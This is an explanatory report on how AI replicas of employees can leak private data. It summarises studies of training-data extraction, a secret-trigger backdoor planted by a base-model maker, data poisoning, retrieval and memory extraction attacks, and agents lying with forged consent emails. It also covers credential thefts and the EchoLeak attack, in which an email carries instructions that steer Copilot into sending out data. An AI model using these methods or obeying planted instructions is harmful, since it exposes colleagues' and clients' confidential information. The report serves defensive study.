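*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured how much a model's memorization of a secret depends on whether the input also contains it. The researchers planted four-digit codes in fine-tuning data, always in the answer that the model had to learn and, in some runs, in the input too. The highest possible exposure for four digits is 13.3 bits. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model they trained to sort bank customers' queries, reached that maximum after 16 appearances when the input didn't contain the code. When it did,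 median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances, about what a model that had learned nothing would score.

The information most at risk in a replica is what the employee was the first to put in writing, such as a price they set, a password they sent or their opinion of a colleague. Unfortunately, this information is also what makes the replica useful.

What other people wrote to the employee is at less risk of extraction, but some risk remains. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital reports to write follow-up plans, with personal details only in the input. They then gave each model the text just before a name, plus the name's first letter. The original 1-billion-weight Llama model completed 25 names correctly and the fine-tuned one 91, though each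 set covered only 15 different people. With an 8-billion-weight model, the count fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore made this leak worse in some models but not in others, and some of the correct completions must have been guesses, since the original models had never seen the reports.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that a secret's exposure depends on the rest of the training data. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every planted code appeared four times, and the full 13.3 bits when other codes in the same data appeared more often. The model memorized codes best when they appeared late in training if the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) was constant, and when they appeared early if the rate shrank over time. A company that plants a few test secrets in its replica's data and finds no leak may therefore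 wrongly conclude that the replica is safe, because the result depends on how the secrets were planted.

### What can an attacker do with only a chat window?

An attacker can extract surprisingly little from an ordinary fine-tuned model. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 5,000 questions and answers and then asked it for the questions. It reproduced 9.1% of them exactly with one wording of the request and 4.6% with another.

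The same paper describes a much stronger attack by the maker of the original model. Before releasing the model, the maker trains it to repeat its training questions when given a secret instruction. The model still does this after a customer fine-tunes it on private data, so the maker can collect that data through the customer's own chat window. In realistic conditions, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 questions, or up to 94.9% if the attacker knew how the questions began. A company can't easily test for this because the secret instruction can be gibberish, but it can reduce the risk by getting its base model from a maker it trusts.

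An outsider can also make a clean model leak more by contributing to its training data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 ordinary ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to repeat a question from its training data when asked to write one on a given topic. The share of other people's questions that the model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. Filters designed to catch odd training examples missed most of the poisoned ones.

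Furukawa and Oprea's scenario is a chatbot that learns from its users. A replica trained on an employee's mailbox can also learn from strangers, because anyone who emails the employee adds text to its future training data. An attacker who can only send email is in a weaker position than the one they tested, though, because the employee decides whether to reply and what to say.

Both attacks recover questions, which in a replica would be the messages that colleagues and clients sent. Zhang and colleagues trace their attack to a default setting in popular training software that makes the model learn to predict the incoming question as well as the answer. Training the model to predict only the employee's replies would remove much of the risk to other people's messages, but none of the risk to the employee's own.

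Attackers can extract more when a service returns the probability of each token along with the text. Many services do, and Li and Wang (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that 13 of 14 vendors either did so or planned to. Their attack uses these probabilities to find the points where a fine-tuned model and a general one would continue differently, then follows the continuation that looks most like training data. The attacker also needs to already know part of each question or answer.

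Someone who steals a model's weights can also see its output probabilities. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker with both the original and fine-tuned weights can test a pool of documents to see which ones best explain the difference. An attacker who steals an adapter can often get both, because the model it attaches to is free to download.

| Attack | Access needed | Result |
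|---|---|---|
| Asking an ordinary fine-tuned model for its training questions | Chat window | 5–9% of questions, exactly |
| Poisoning the training data, then asking | Chat window and 50 planted examples | 8.8% of questions, almost exactly, against 2.4% without poisoning |
| Secret instruction hidden in the base model | Chat window, and having made the base model | Up to 76.3% of questions, exactly |
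| Filling in a blanked-out name in Enron email | Token probabilities and the rest of the sentence | 12.7% of names with GPT-2 Large |
| Matching documents to the change in weights | Both sets of weights and a pool of likely documents | Identifies likely training documents |

The chat-window attacks are also slow. Furukawa and Oprea's attack needs about 40,000 answers, which a company would notice if it limited how many questions one account could ask. An attacker who has stolen the weights can question their own copy of the model without the company limiting or noticing it.

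### Was this document in the training data?

An attacker who already has a document can try to find out whether the employee had it too by testing whether it was in the model's training data. This is called membership inference. It could confirm that a leaked draft of a merger agreement is genuine, or that an executive received a warning they later denied seeing.

Membership inference does no better than guessing on the huge datasets that general models learn from, because each document passes through training about once. It works much better on fine-tuned models, which see a small set of documents several times, as Du, Li and colleagues explain. Lukas and colleagues tested it on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on European court cases. They scored each sentence by how much more likely it was under that model than under similar models trained on other cases. A sentence from the training data scored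 higher than one from outside it 96% of the time. Adapters leak too, and the equivalent figure for them was about 77% in earlier work that *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) reviews.

### Removing secrets and duplicates

Companies try to remove secrets before training with software that tags names, numbers and addresses and replaces each with a blank. Lukas and colleagues cite a tagger that finds 97% of names in hospital records but only 80% of care-unit numbers. At 97%, a mailbox with 100,000 mentions of names would still contain 3,000 of them after cleaning.

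In the researchers' own test on court cases, removing personal details from the training text cut the share that could be extracted from 23% to zero. This overstates the protection, because the same software removed the details and later searched for them, so the test couldn't count any that the software had missed. The model trained on the cleaned text was also worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words it was choosing between, was 16, compared with 9 for the model trained on the full text.

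Business secrets are harder to screen out than names. A tool that tags personal data won't flag "we're dropping the Bristol supplier in May", because the sentence contains none. Attackers can sometimes work out a blanked-out name from the words around it. Having another AI model rewrite every email avoids exact copies, but *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* warns that rewritten text isn't automatically private and comes with no formal guarantee.

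Deleting duplicates should help, since repetition strengthens memorization. Email contains many duplicates because every reply quotes the messages below it, so one careless line in a long thread can appear twenty times. Software that removes identical emails won't remove a password that appears in ten different ones. Repetition also explains only part of the leakage. In the hospital data, Szep and colleagues found that how often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often it leaked. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

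### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. To achieve it, the training program caps the influence of each example on the weights and then adds random noise. The guarantee compares two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record. For any outcome *O* that an attacker might look for,

Pr(*O* after training on *D*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*O* after training on *D′*) + δ

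A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and a stronger guarantee. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, which the calculations here ignore.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain email was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 1. By the inequality, anything the attacker sees the model do is at most e^ε times as likely with the email as without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds can therefore grow by at most that factor. With ε = 1, they reach at most 2.72 to 1, or about 73% certainty.

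Lukas and colleagues used ε = 8, similar to the values they cite for Apple's and Google's products. The factor is then 2,981 and an attacker could in theory be 99.97% certain, so the formal guarantee is nearly worthless. Even so, it cut the success rate of the Enron reconstruction attack from 12.7% to 0.6%. The guarantee covers the worst possible attacker and data, and real attacks are much weaker than that. A company that relies on a large ε is assuming that future attacks will be too.

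Differential privacy for individual records gives weaker protection to a fact that appears in several of them. If ten emails contain the same password and each is protected with ε = 1, the bound for the password is only ε = 10, which would let an attacker go from 50% to 99.995% certainty. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a colleague's cancer diagnosis discussed in a small group. Differential privacy hides who wrote about it, but the model may still reveal the diagnosis.

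The noise also makes the model worse. Perplexity on the court cases rose from 9 to 14, and Szep and colleagues found that results varied widely between training runs. In one of their tests, the noise reduced leaks by over 60%, more than any other defense. Overall, though, they got steadier results by training the finished model to withhold personal details or to forget particular ones. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues report that differential privacy stopped their basic poisoning attack but not a second one designed to get past it. The inequality is a mathematical result, so the second attack presumably exploits the leakage that ε still permits.

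### Hiding a person from their own replica

Protecting single emails suits a replica fairly well because the person's style runs through thousands of messages. The model can learn that style while the noise added in training hides what any one message contains. But much of the useful knowledge is both confidential and repeated. If a finance chief mentions the company's spending limits in forty emails, the replica will learn them, and an attacker can ask for them.

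A company could extend the guarantee to everything the person wrote. *D* would then be the person's whole mailbox, and *D′* would be empty. With ε = 1, the replica would have to behave almost like a model that had never seen the mailbox. If colleagues questioned one of the two, chosen by a coin flip, they could correctly identify it at most 73% of the time, however many questions they asked. Such a replica would leak almost nothing about the employee because training would have taught it so little about them.

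One compromise is to protect each correspondent instead of the employee. The model could then learn how an account manager writes, because that shows up in messages to everyone, but it would learn little about any one client, and knowing the clients is most of the job.

Segal and colleagues have a less demanding method that doesn't add noise. It runs two models trained on different data and gives each possible next token the lower of their two scores, so a secret that only one model was trained on is unlikely to appear in the output. For all but about 20 of the 32,000 possible tokens, it also replaces the fine-tuned scores with those of the original model. They saw no loss of quality in their tests, which did not include imitating a person. The method has the same weakness with repetition, because a spending limit mentioned in forty emails would probably end up in both models' training data.

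Builders may do better to train a replica on only a small part of the employee's mailbox. In imitation tests by Shi and colleagues, a small model fine-tuned on 500 messages fooled some judges, though training on the full history worked better. The employee could read 500 messages in an afternoon and remove anything sensitive. The replica would then have to look up any other information in a store where the company can at least check who is asking.

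## What can leak from a replica that looks up files and remembers conversations?

A replica that looks up files can use everything the employee it models is allowed to read, but it answers colleagues who may have less access. If it gives each colleague only what they could already open, they gain little by asking it. If it gives them more, something has to decide which facts it may share, and a wrong decision can leak information. Unlike facts memorized in a model's weights, files usually come with a company record of who may open each one. How much that record helps depends on when the software checks it.

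### One question, from search to answer

Suppose Ruth runs a software project and her replica can search all her files. Tom, a designer on the project, is allowed to read the project plan but not the salary file. He asks the replica whether the project can afford to keep Elena, an engineer, for another two months.

The software first works out who is asking, usually from Tom's login. It then searches Ruth's files for the passages closest to the question. A leak can start if the search runs with Ruth's permissions instead of Tom's, which is an easy mistake because the builder connected the replica to Ruth's account. In that case, the search returns two passages. The one from the plan shows that Elena works on the project half time and that $11,000 is left in the budget. The one from the salary file shows that she earns $96,000 a year.

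The software adds both passages to the model's context, next to its standing instructions and any notes from memory. The model can now use the salary in anything it writes. It replies that two more months of Elena's time would cost about $8,000, so the budget covers it.

This answer is correct and useful, and it doesn't mention a salary. But Tom knows from the plan that Elena works half time, so he can calculate that a full month of her work costs $8,000 and a full year $96,000. A program that scans answers for figures from the salary file would not catch this leak, because the answer doesn't contain $96,000.

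The replica's memory can then spread the leak. If the software saves a note that two more months of Elena's time cost $8,000, the figure is in a database without the access rules that protected the salary file. The replica could repeat it a month later to someone outside the project.

### Filtering the files or instructing the model

One way to prevent this is filtering: the search software checks Tom's permissions and removes the salary file before the model sees anything. The replica would then answer that $11,000 is left and that Tom should ask Ruth what Elena's time costs. The alternative is to let the model see both files and instruct it not to reveal confidential details. This can produce better answers, but it relies on the model to follow the instruction even when someone is trying to make it disobey.

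He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested how well such an instruction holds. They gave four models access to 1,000 medical questions and answers. The attacker could only send messages and read the replies. A record counted as extracted if a reply reproduced it almost word for word. The table compares their attack, SECRET, with the best of five others.

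| Model | Best other attack, no instruction | Best other attack, with instruction | SECRET, no instruction | SECRET, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.1% | 0% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.3% | 16.4% | 49.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.2% | 0% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 17.8% | 48.7% | 49.4% |

SECRET uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite the request for the retrieved text until the target model stops refusing. The rest of each message steers the search toward records the attacker hasn't seen yet. Each message retrieved ten records, so the attacker needed at least 100 messages to see them all. The figures in the table are for about 300 messages.

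The instruction stopped the other attacks completely on two of the models, but it did almost nothing against an attacker who had searched for the right wording. These models are one to two years old. Newer ones may refuse more often, but an attacker can run the same search on the newer models.

He and colleagues also ran SECRET against the models without the record store and recovered nothing. This is the best argument for filtering, because a model cannot repeat a file it never received, however someone words the question.

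In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks and four defenses on data that included Enron's email. One defense used a language model to reject suspicious questions, which blocked most attacks. The exception was IKEA, which asks only natural-sounding questions about the subject and never requests a copy of the text. IKEA also got past an instruction to withhold sensitive text. Its answers were paraphrases, so it looks weak when researchers measure copying, but a paraphrase can still reveal confidential information such as a layoff plan.

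Another defense drops passages that match the question poorly. This weakened attacks that used strange text to reach unusual parts of the store. A strict setting stopped nearly every attack, but it also made the search miss much of what honest users needed. Some builders turn emails into a graph of short facts ("Ruth manages Elena") to improve answers. Qi and colleagues also found that this let attackers extract more private information per word than leaving the emails whole.

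Filtering has its own weaknesses. It enforces whatever permissions the company has set, even if they let every employee open a sensitive file. Such a file may have been safe in practice because nobody knew which folder to look in, but a replica can find it in response to a plain question. If the replica searches copies of documents, removing Tom from a document has no effect on that search until the software updates the copy's access list. Memory notes, skill files and fine-tuned weights mix material from many documents, so they have no single access list to check.

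A company could avoid the conflict by building the replica only from material that everyone who can use it is allowed to read. That is the safest design for a replica open to all staff, like Circle's, but it excludes most of the material that makes an ordinary colleague's replica useful.

### Copying a store with ordinary questions

Filtering limits what each person can get from a replica, but it doesn't stop them from taking everything they are allowed to see. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the databases and document stores behind AI agents by asking questions that looked like ordinary use. Their attacker could see only the agent's final answers, not its instructions or searches.

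Extracting all the records from an agent is harder than from a plain search system because the agent decides which source to consult and shortens the question before searching. A question about refund rules may go to the product handbook, and a long description of symptoms may become a search for "headache" that returns the same records as last time. To reach a particular source, the ToolSiphon attack words its questions to fit that source better than the others. To find new records, it asks about names and identification numbers from earlier answers, since an agent is likely to keep those when it shortens a question.

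ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of the records on average when the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other sources, and 66.3% without them. It also worked on GPTs, Coze and Dify, which are platforms for building custom agents.

Zang and colleagues did not try to get around access rules, so their result applies even to a replica that enforces those rules perfectly. If Tom may read 5,000 client records through Ruth's replica, he or somebody using his account could probably collect most of them by asking questions. Tom could also open the files one at a time, but a company's security team is more likely to notice 5,000 downloads than a long series of reasonable questions. Limiting how many questions one account can ask would help, but an effective limit would annoy people who rely on the replica.

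### What the replica remembers

A replica's memory can hold notes about the people who talk to it, such as Tom's question about the budget, and about the employee it models, such as Ruth's opinion of a supplier. The first extraction attacks targeted agents that kept every user's notes in one shared store. According to Zang and colleagues, an early attack called MEXTRA retrieved stored conversations using only questions and answers. *ADAM*, published in April 2026, estimates what the memory probably contains and chooses the questions likely to reveal the most. Its best result was a 100% success rate.

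The usual defense is isolation, which ties each user's notes to an identifier so that nobody else's questions can retrieve them. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 all do this, and that it completely blocks attacks by other users. Isolation can keep Tom's conversations with a replica away from Elena, but it can't protect the notes about Ruth in the same way, because colleagues consult the replica for those notes.

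Gao and colleagues then showed that isolated notes can leak through an agent's tools. When an agent uses an outside service, its request may include details from memory, such as a patient's health conditions when it books a medical appointment. In their attack, SPORE, a malicious service sends replies that cause the agent to look up more memories and include them in later requests. Most platforms cap the number of requests an agent can make for each question, typically at 5 to 20, so SPORE also leaves text in the agent's memory that restarts the process later.

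SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records from agents running on GPT-5 mini when there was no limit on how often users could trigger the malicious service, and 47.0% when they triggered it 20 times. A replica that uses a third-party scheduling tool could leak records this way even if no colleague asks an improper question. The company can reduce the risk by controlling which tools the replica uses and checking what it sends them.

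Newer models still leak private data. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tested an attack that uses social interaction against agents with a memory system called Hindsight. As the title suggests, the attack exploits confusion over whose preferences the agent has stored. It leaked private data in 50.0% and 56.8% of tests on two GPT-5.6 models, and 68% to 74% on DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.8 models. Two of the three older attacks in the same comparison never succeeded on GPT-5.6, so a company that tested its replica only against those two could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

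*MemPot*, a defense presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, plants decoy records in the memory. An optimization process writes them so that an attacker's questions are likely to retrieve them and an ordinary user's are not. The software then applies a sequential test, which updates the evidence after every question:

evidence = product, over all questions so far, of P(result | attacker) / P(result | ordinary user)

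Suppose that an attacker's question retrieves a decoy 30% of the time and an ordinary question 1% of the time. Each question that retrieves a decoy multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 30, and each question that doesn't multiplies them by about 0.71. After two decoys in five questions, the odds are about 320 times what they were at the start, and the software can raise an alarm. The method could suit replicas because it doesn't need to recognize a malicious question from its wording. But the builder would have to keep the decoys out of real answers, because a colleague who received an invented salary or price might act on it.

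### Who may learn what from whom

Emails are harder to filter than files, because an email has no access list apart from its sender and recipients. If Ruth's replica used only the emails that Tom had received, it would tell him nothing new from her mail. Much of the replica's value comes from telling Tom facts that he has not seen but that Ruth would happily share, and no access list records which facts those are.

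The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, offers a way to think about these facts. Under this theory, the norms of the situation determine whether a disclosure is right or wrong. Those norms depend on whose information it is, who shares it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor can properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist treating the patient, but not with the patient's employer.

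*Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an office example. Emily sends her assistant, David, the time of a meeting and her ID number. Mike, who works for Emily, asks David's AI agent for both, but he is entitled only to the meeting time. If both facts are in one email, a filter that works on whole documents will either block the email, so Mike gets neither fact, or let it through, so he gets both.

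The theory describes what David's agent should do, but following it is hard. Companies rarely write down who may learn which facts, so the agent has to infer the norms. It also has to know who is asking and why, and often the only evidence of why is what the asker writes.

### Agents under questioning

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) tests what happens when one AI agent lies to get private information from another. In each simulation, an agent shares something sensitive with a second agent, which has instructions to maintain the highest standards of privacy. A third agent then tries to get the information from the second over several messages. The agents use imitation versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion.

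In 100 scenarios, with a questioner that simply tried to obtain the information, an agent running on GPT-4.1 leaked in 19.2% of runs and one running on the smaller GPT-4.1 nano in 42.4%. Zhang and Yang mostly report a stricter measure that also reflects speed. An item that leaks on the agent's *l*-th action scores

1 − log *l* / log(*l* + 1)

so that a leak on the first action scores 1, one on the second scores 0.37, and an item that never leaks scores 0. The average over all items, as a percentage, is the leak score.

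They then let another language model study the transcripts and improve each side in turn. They started with five scenarios in which plain requests had produced a leak score of only 3.4%. The improved questioner claimed that the person had already consented and added a false deadline, which raised the score to 76.0%. Instructing the defending agent to get confirmation from the person cut the score to 2.5%. The questioner then sent a consent message in the person's name from its own email address and cited it as proof, which raised the score to 42.2%. Finally, instructing the defending agent to verify the sender's identity at every step and contact the person if necessary cut the score to 7.1%. In the 100 scenarios, this final defense held the score to 4.9% against the strongest version of the attack.

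Zhang and Yang think no human would fall for a consent email from the wrong address. In their small live test, an agent running on GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Atlas browser with a real Outlook account accepted the fake consent in 3 of 5 trials. Five trials are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the weakness also occurs outside the simulation.

If a replica runs inside a company's own chat system, ordinary software can confirm whose account sent a message, so the language model doesn't have to judge. That would stop someone from using a false name, but not from using a stolen account or giving a false reason for asking.

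Wen and colleagues, including Zhang and Yang, compared three defenses in 2026. A standing instruction tells the agent at the start to protect privacy. A guard model checks outgoing messages and blocks any that look improper. An instructor model reads what has just come in and gives the agent specific advice before it replies, such as to decline a request for a credit score. They measured the share of protected items that stayed secret and the share of legitimate items that the agent passed on. The strategic questioners used tactics found by the same kind of search as in the 2025 study.

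| Defense | Kept secret from ordinary questioners | Kept secret from strategic questioners | Kept secret from new strategic questioners, after improving the defense on past failures | Legitimate items shared in 100 new scenarios, after the same improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 8.8% | – | – |
| Standing instruction | 48.1% | 11.8% | 55.1% | 82.7% |
| Guard model | 42.3% | 14.6% | 50.3% | 69.0% |
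| Instructor model | 66.2% | 32.3% | 79.5% | 80.6% |

The guard model often let leaks through because it took the fact that Emily's message had not been blocked as evidence that sharing was acceptable. Training made it stricter, but it could only block messages, not explain how to fix them. When a message mixed permitted and forbidden facts, the agent sometimes kept resending it, then gave up and shared nothing.

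The instructor model did best, keeping 94.2% of protected items secret in the 100 new scenarios. About one item in 17 still leaked, which might be tolerable for meeting details but not for salaries. The instructor is therefore best suited to protecting the facts that remain after filtering, while the company keeps its most sensitive files away from the model. The main agent in these tests was GPT-4.1 mini, and a stronger one would probably leak less, as GPT-4.1 did in the earlier simulations.

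### Viven's permission system

Viven says it has solved this problem with a technique called "pairwise context and privacy". According to SiliconANGLE, the language models behind the twins can determine what they may share with the person asking. The models have information on who is authorized to open a sensitive file, and they are trained to decline questions about an employee's personal life. The name suggests that Viven sets limits for each pair of people, so that Ruth's twin would treat Tom and Elena differently. That is close to contextual integrity, and better than giving everyone the same access.

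Most importantly, this description doesn't say whether software removes forbidden files before the model sees them or the model sees everything and decides what to reveal. Taken literally, it describes the second design, which failed in the tests by He and colleagues. Viven may well filter first and have described its system loosely. If it also fine-tunes a model on each employee's email, filtering would not remove whatever that model has memorized.

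Viven also offers "team-level twins" that combine a whole department's knowledge, so a chief executive can question the whole accounting team at once. The system would have to account for the permissions of everyone whose files went into the twin. A fact that one accountant may share with the asker could become confidential when combined with another accountant's files.

No outside test of these controls seems to be public. SiliconANGLE judged that the safeguards "seem to be effective" because Viven had gained momentum with customers, but customer growth doesn't show that the safeguards work. A proper test would plant known facts in files with different permissions, let people in different roles question the twin for several days, and count both the leaks and the legitimate questions it refused. Viven could publish such a test without revealing how its system works.

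Viven's other safeguard is a history that shows employees every question their twin received and who asked it. It should deter a nosy colleague, who would know that Ruth might read the question. But Ruth has to check the history, and few busy people will do that every week. After an employee leaves, nobody may read it. Ruth also could not tell from the log that someone had used a stolen account, and harmless-looking questions like ToolSiphon's would not stand out. Software that looks for patterns across the whole history would catch more than an employee scrolling through it.

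The conversation history is also sensitive, because it can show that Tom asked a personnel manager's twin about parental leave or a lawyer's twin how to report a boss. Tom might have assumed that asking software was more private than asking the person.

### Adding up harmless answers

Permissions control access to documents, but people can work out secrets by combining facts that are harmless separately. Suppose a personnel manager's replica is allowed to give the average salary of any team of five or more. A colleague asks about a team of six and learns that the average is $80,000. A new engineer joins, the colleague asks again, and the average is now $82,000. Both answers followed the rule, but the colleague can calculate, without opening the salary file, that the new engineer earns 7 × $82,000 − 6 × $80,000 = $94,000.

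Rough inferences are easier to make than exact ones. An employee could ask several managers' replicas whether the managers are free on a certain morning, whether the Leeds office needs new laptops next year and who is reviewing its lease. The answers might let the employee guess that the office is closing. Mireshghallah and Li treat both this kind of inference and the gathering of scattered facts as privacy harms separate from memorization. In their example of gathering, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat, which could answer a password-recovery question, in a comment hidden in a web page's code.

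An attacker can also ask an ordinary chatbot the same question to find out which parts of the replica's answer came from private files. Anything that appears only in the replica's answer probably came from the employee's records. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (2025) automated this comparison and reported success rates above 92% on company emails and medical conversations. The method worked best when the records covered a narrow subject, as one employee's files often do.

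A company could make such inferences harder by adding a little noise to averages, as differential privacy does in training, or by tracking what each person has already learned. Tracking fails if two colleagues share their answers. It also requires judging what a set of facts implies, which is difficult for people as well as software. A human manager may notice when someone keeps asking odd questions about Leeds, but a replica without memory can't connect one question to the next.

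Refusals can leak information too. If a replica usually says it knows of no plans to close an office, but says it can't discuss Leeds, the asker has reason to suspect a plan to close Leeds. Filtering avoids this if the software removes forbidden files without telling the model, because the model then gives the same answer whether or not a plan exists. But the asker may take "I can't find any plan to close Leeds" as Ruth's own assurance, even though Ruth may have helped write the plan.

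## What can an attacker do with the accounts and keys a replica holds?

An attacker with a replica's credentials can read the modeled employee's mail, copy customer records or request payments, as far as those credentials allow. The company issues some credentials so that the replica can do its job, but the replica may also have access to others by accident, such as a password the employee once pasted into a chat that the replica now searches. An attacker can steal either kind or trick the replica into using them. Companies can limit the damage most by giving the replica its own identity, so that a payment system can tell it apart from the employee and apply stricter rules to it.

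### Passwords in the source material

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 28% of the credential leaks GitGuardian recorded inside companies in 2025 were only in tools for chat, task tracking and shared notes, such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. Another 68% were only in code, and 4% were in both. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds exposed credentials, rated 56.7% of the leaks in workplace tools as critical, against 43.7% of those in code. One reason it gives is that people often share credentials in chats while fixing something urgent.

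These are shares of the leaks GitGuardian found, so they don't show how many employees have a working password in their messages. But builders draw on the same tools for replicas. A new colleague could ask Ruth's replica how to get into the test server, and the replica might quote a message in which Ruth sent someone the password. An attacker using that colleague's account could ask the same question.

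Many old credentials still work. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. They came from public code, some of it probably abandoned hobby projects, so the share may be lower for companies' own credentials. Still, a replica that draws on 15 years of email, like Josh Bersin's, gives an attacker many old messages to search.

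A company can scan the messages for passwords and keys before building the replica. Scanners are good at spotting keys with a fixed format, but a line such as "same as last year with a 7 on the end" has no fixed format. Replacing the password works better than deleting the message because it makes every copy of the old password useless, including one that a fine-tuned model has memorized and nobody can delete.

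### Keys the replica needs for its work

A replica needs credentials to act, so a company can't just remove them. Most business software issues them under OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without knowing that person's password. When an employee connects a replica to her mailbox, she approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the mail system gives the replica an access token. The replica may also get a refresh token, which lasts longer and can be traded for a new access token when the old one expires. Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, so the mail system accepts them from anyone who presents them.

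Even read-only access to Ruth's mail often lets a thief take over accounts that the replica never had access to, because many online services send password-reset links by email.

Builders sometimes store these keys carelessly. Many agents connect to their tools through a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and keep the settings in a file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in MCP settings files in public code in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked at the time. It notes that some official setup guides show users how to put keys in these files.

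### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and each connection required a token. A hacking group used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from those businesses from at least August 8 to August 18, 2025, according to Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

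The thieves used issued tokens to open the databases, so they needed no customer's password and no flaw in Salesforce itself. After copying the data, they searched it for credentials that staff or customers had pasted there, such as passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's researchers think the thieves mainly wanted these credentials.

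Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, 12 days after the first known theft. The thieves had deleted the records of their searches, but Salesforce's logs survived. Google later found that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. It advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the platform as stolen.

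A company that sells replicas holds the same kind of tokens for all its customers as Drift did, and a similar theft from such a company could be worse. Google said the thieves could reach only the mailboxes that a customer had specifically connected to Drift, but a replica product that learns from email would be connected to nearly every user's mailbox.

### One user's agent files

The personal agent whose files malware stole in early 2026 was OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers. According to Hudson Rock, the security company that found the infection, the stolen data included a token for connecting to the agent, a private key that identified the user's device, the agent's memory files and a file of instructions called *soul.md*. The agent's instructions were to be "bold with internal actions", such as reading and organizing.

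According to The Hacker News, the token would let an attacker control the agent remotely only if the user's computer accepted connections from outside. The attacker could also use it to pose as the user's device when sending requests to the AI service. Hudson Rock inferred from the instructions that the memory files probably held private messages and calendar events. It does not report that anyone used the stolen files. Both accounts describe the same victim.

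The theft may have been less accidental than it first seemed. Hudson Rock says the malware had no special module for OpenClaw, but cites OpenClaw's folder as an example of the names the malware searched for. Hudson Rock, which sells protection against this kind of malware, expects criminals to write dedicated modules for agents.

An agent may keep its access tokens on the same laptop as the skill file it loads to imitate an employee. A thief who copied both could then impersonate the employee and use the accounts.

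Users also publish such files. GitGuardian found more than 180 credentials in OpenClaw folders that users had put online. One credential gave access to a healthcare company's entire collection of internal documents.

### EchoLeak, and replicas that use their own keys

An attacker who can't steal a token may still be able to steer an agent that holds one. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. They made it public in June. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which worked roughly as follows:

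1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot's search retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the details in it, to the attacker's server.

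The researchers had to get past several of Microsoft's defenses, including a filter for planted instructions. The employee only had to use Copilot normally, without opening the email or clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" attack of its kind, meaning that it worked on a commercial product. Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used it.

Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the researchers needed the image to get the data out. An attacker may not need an image if a replica can write to people in the employee's name, because the planted text could include an instruction to send the documents. Colleagues would also be asking the replica questions all day, and any of those questions might lead it to retrieve the attacker's email.

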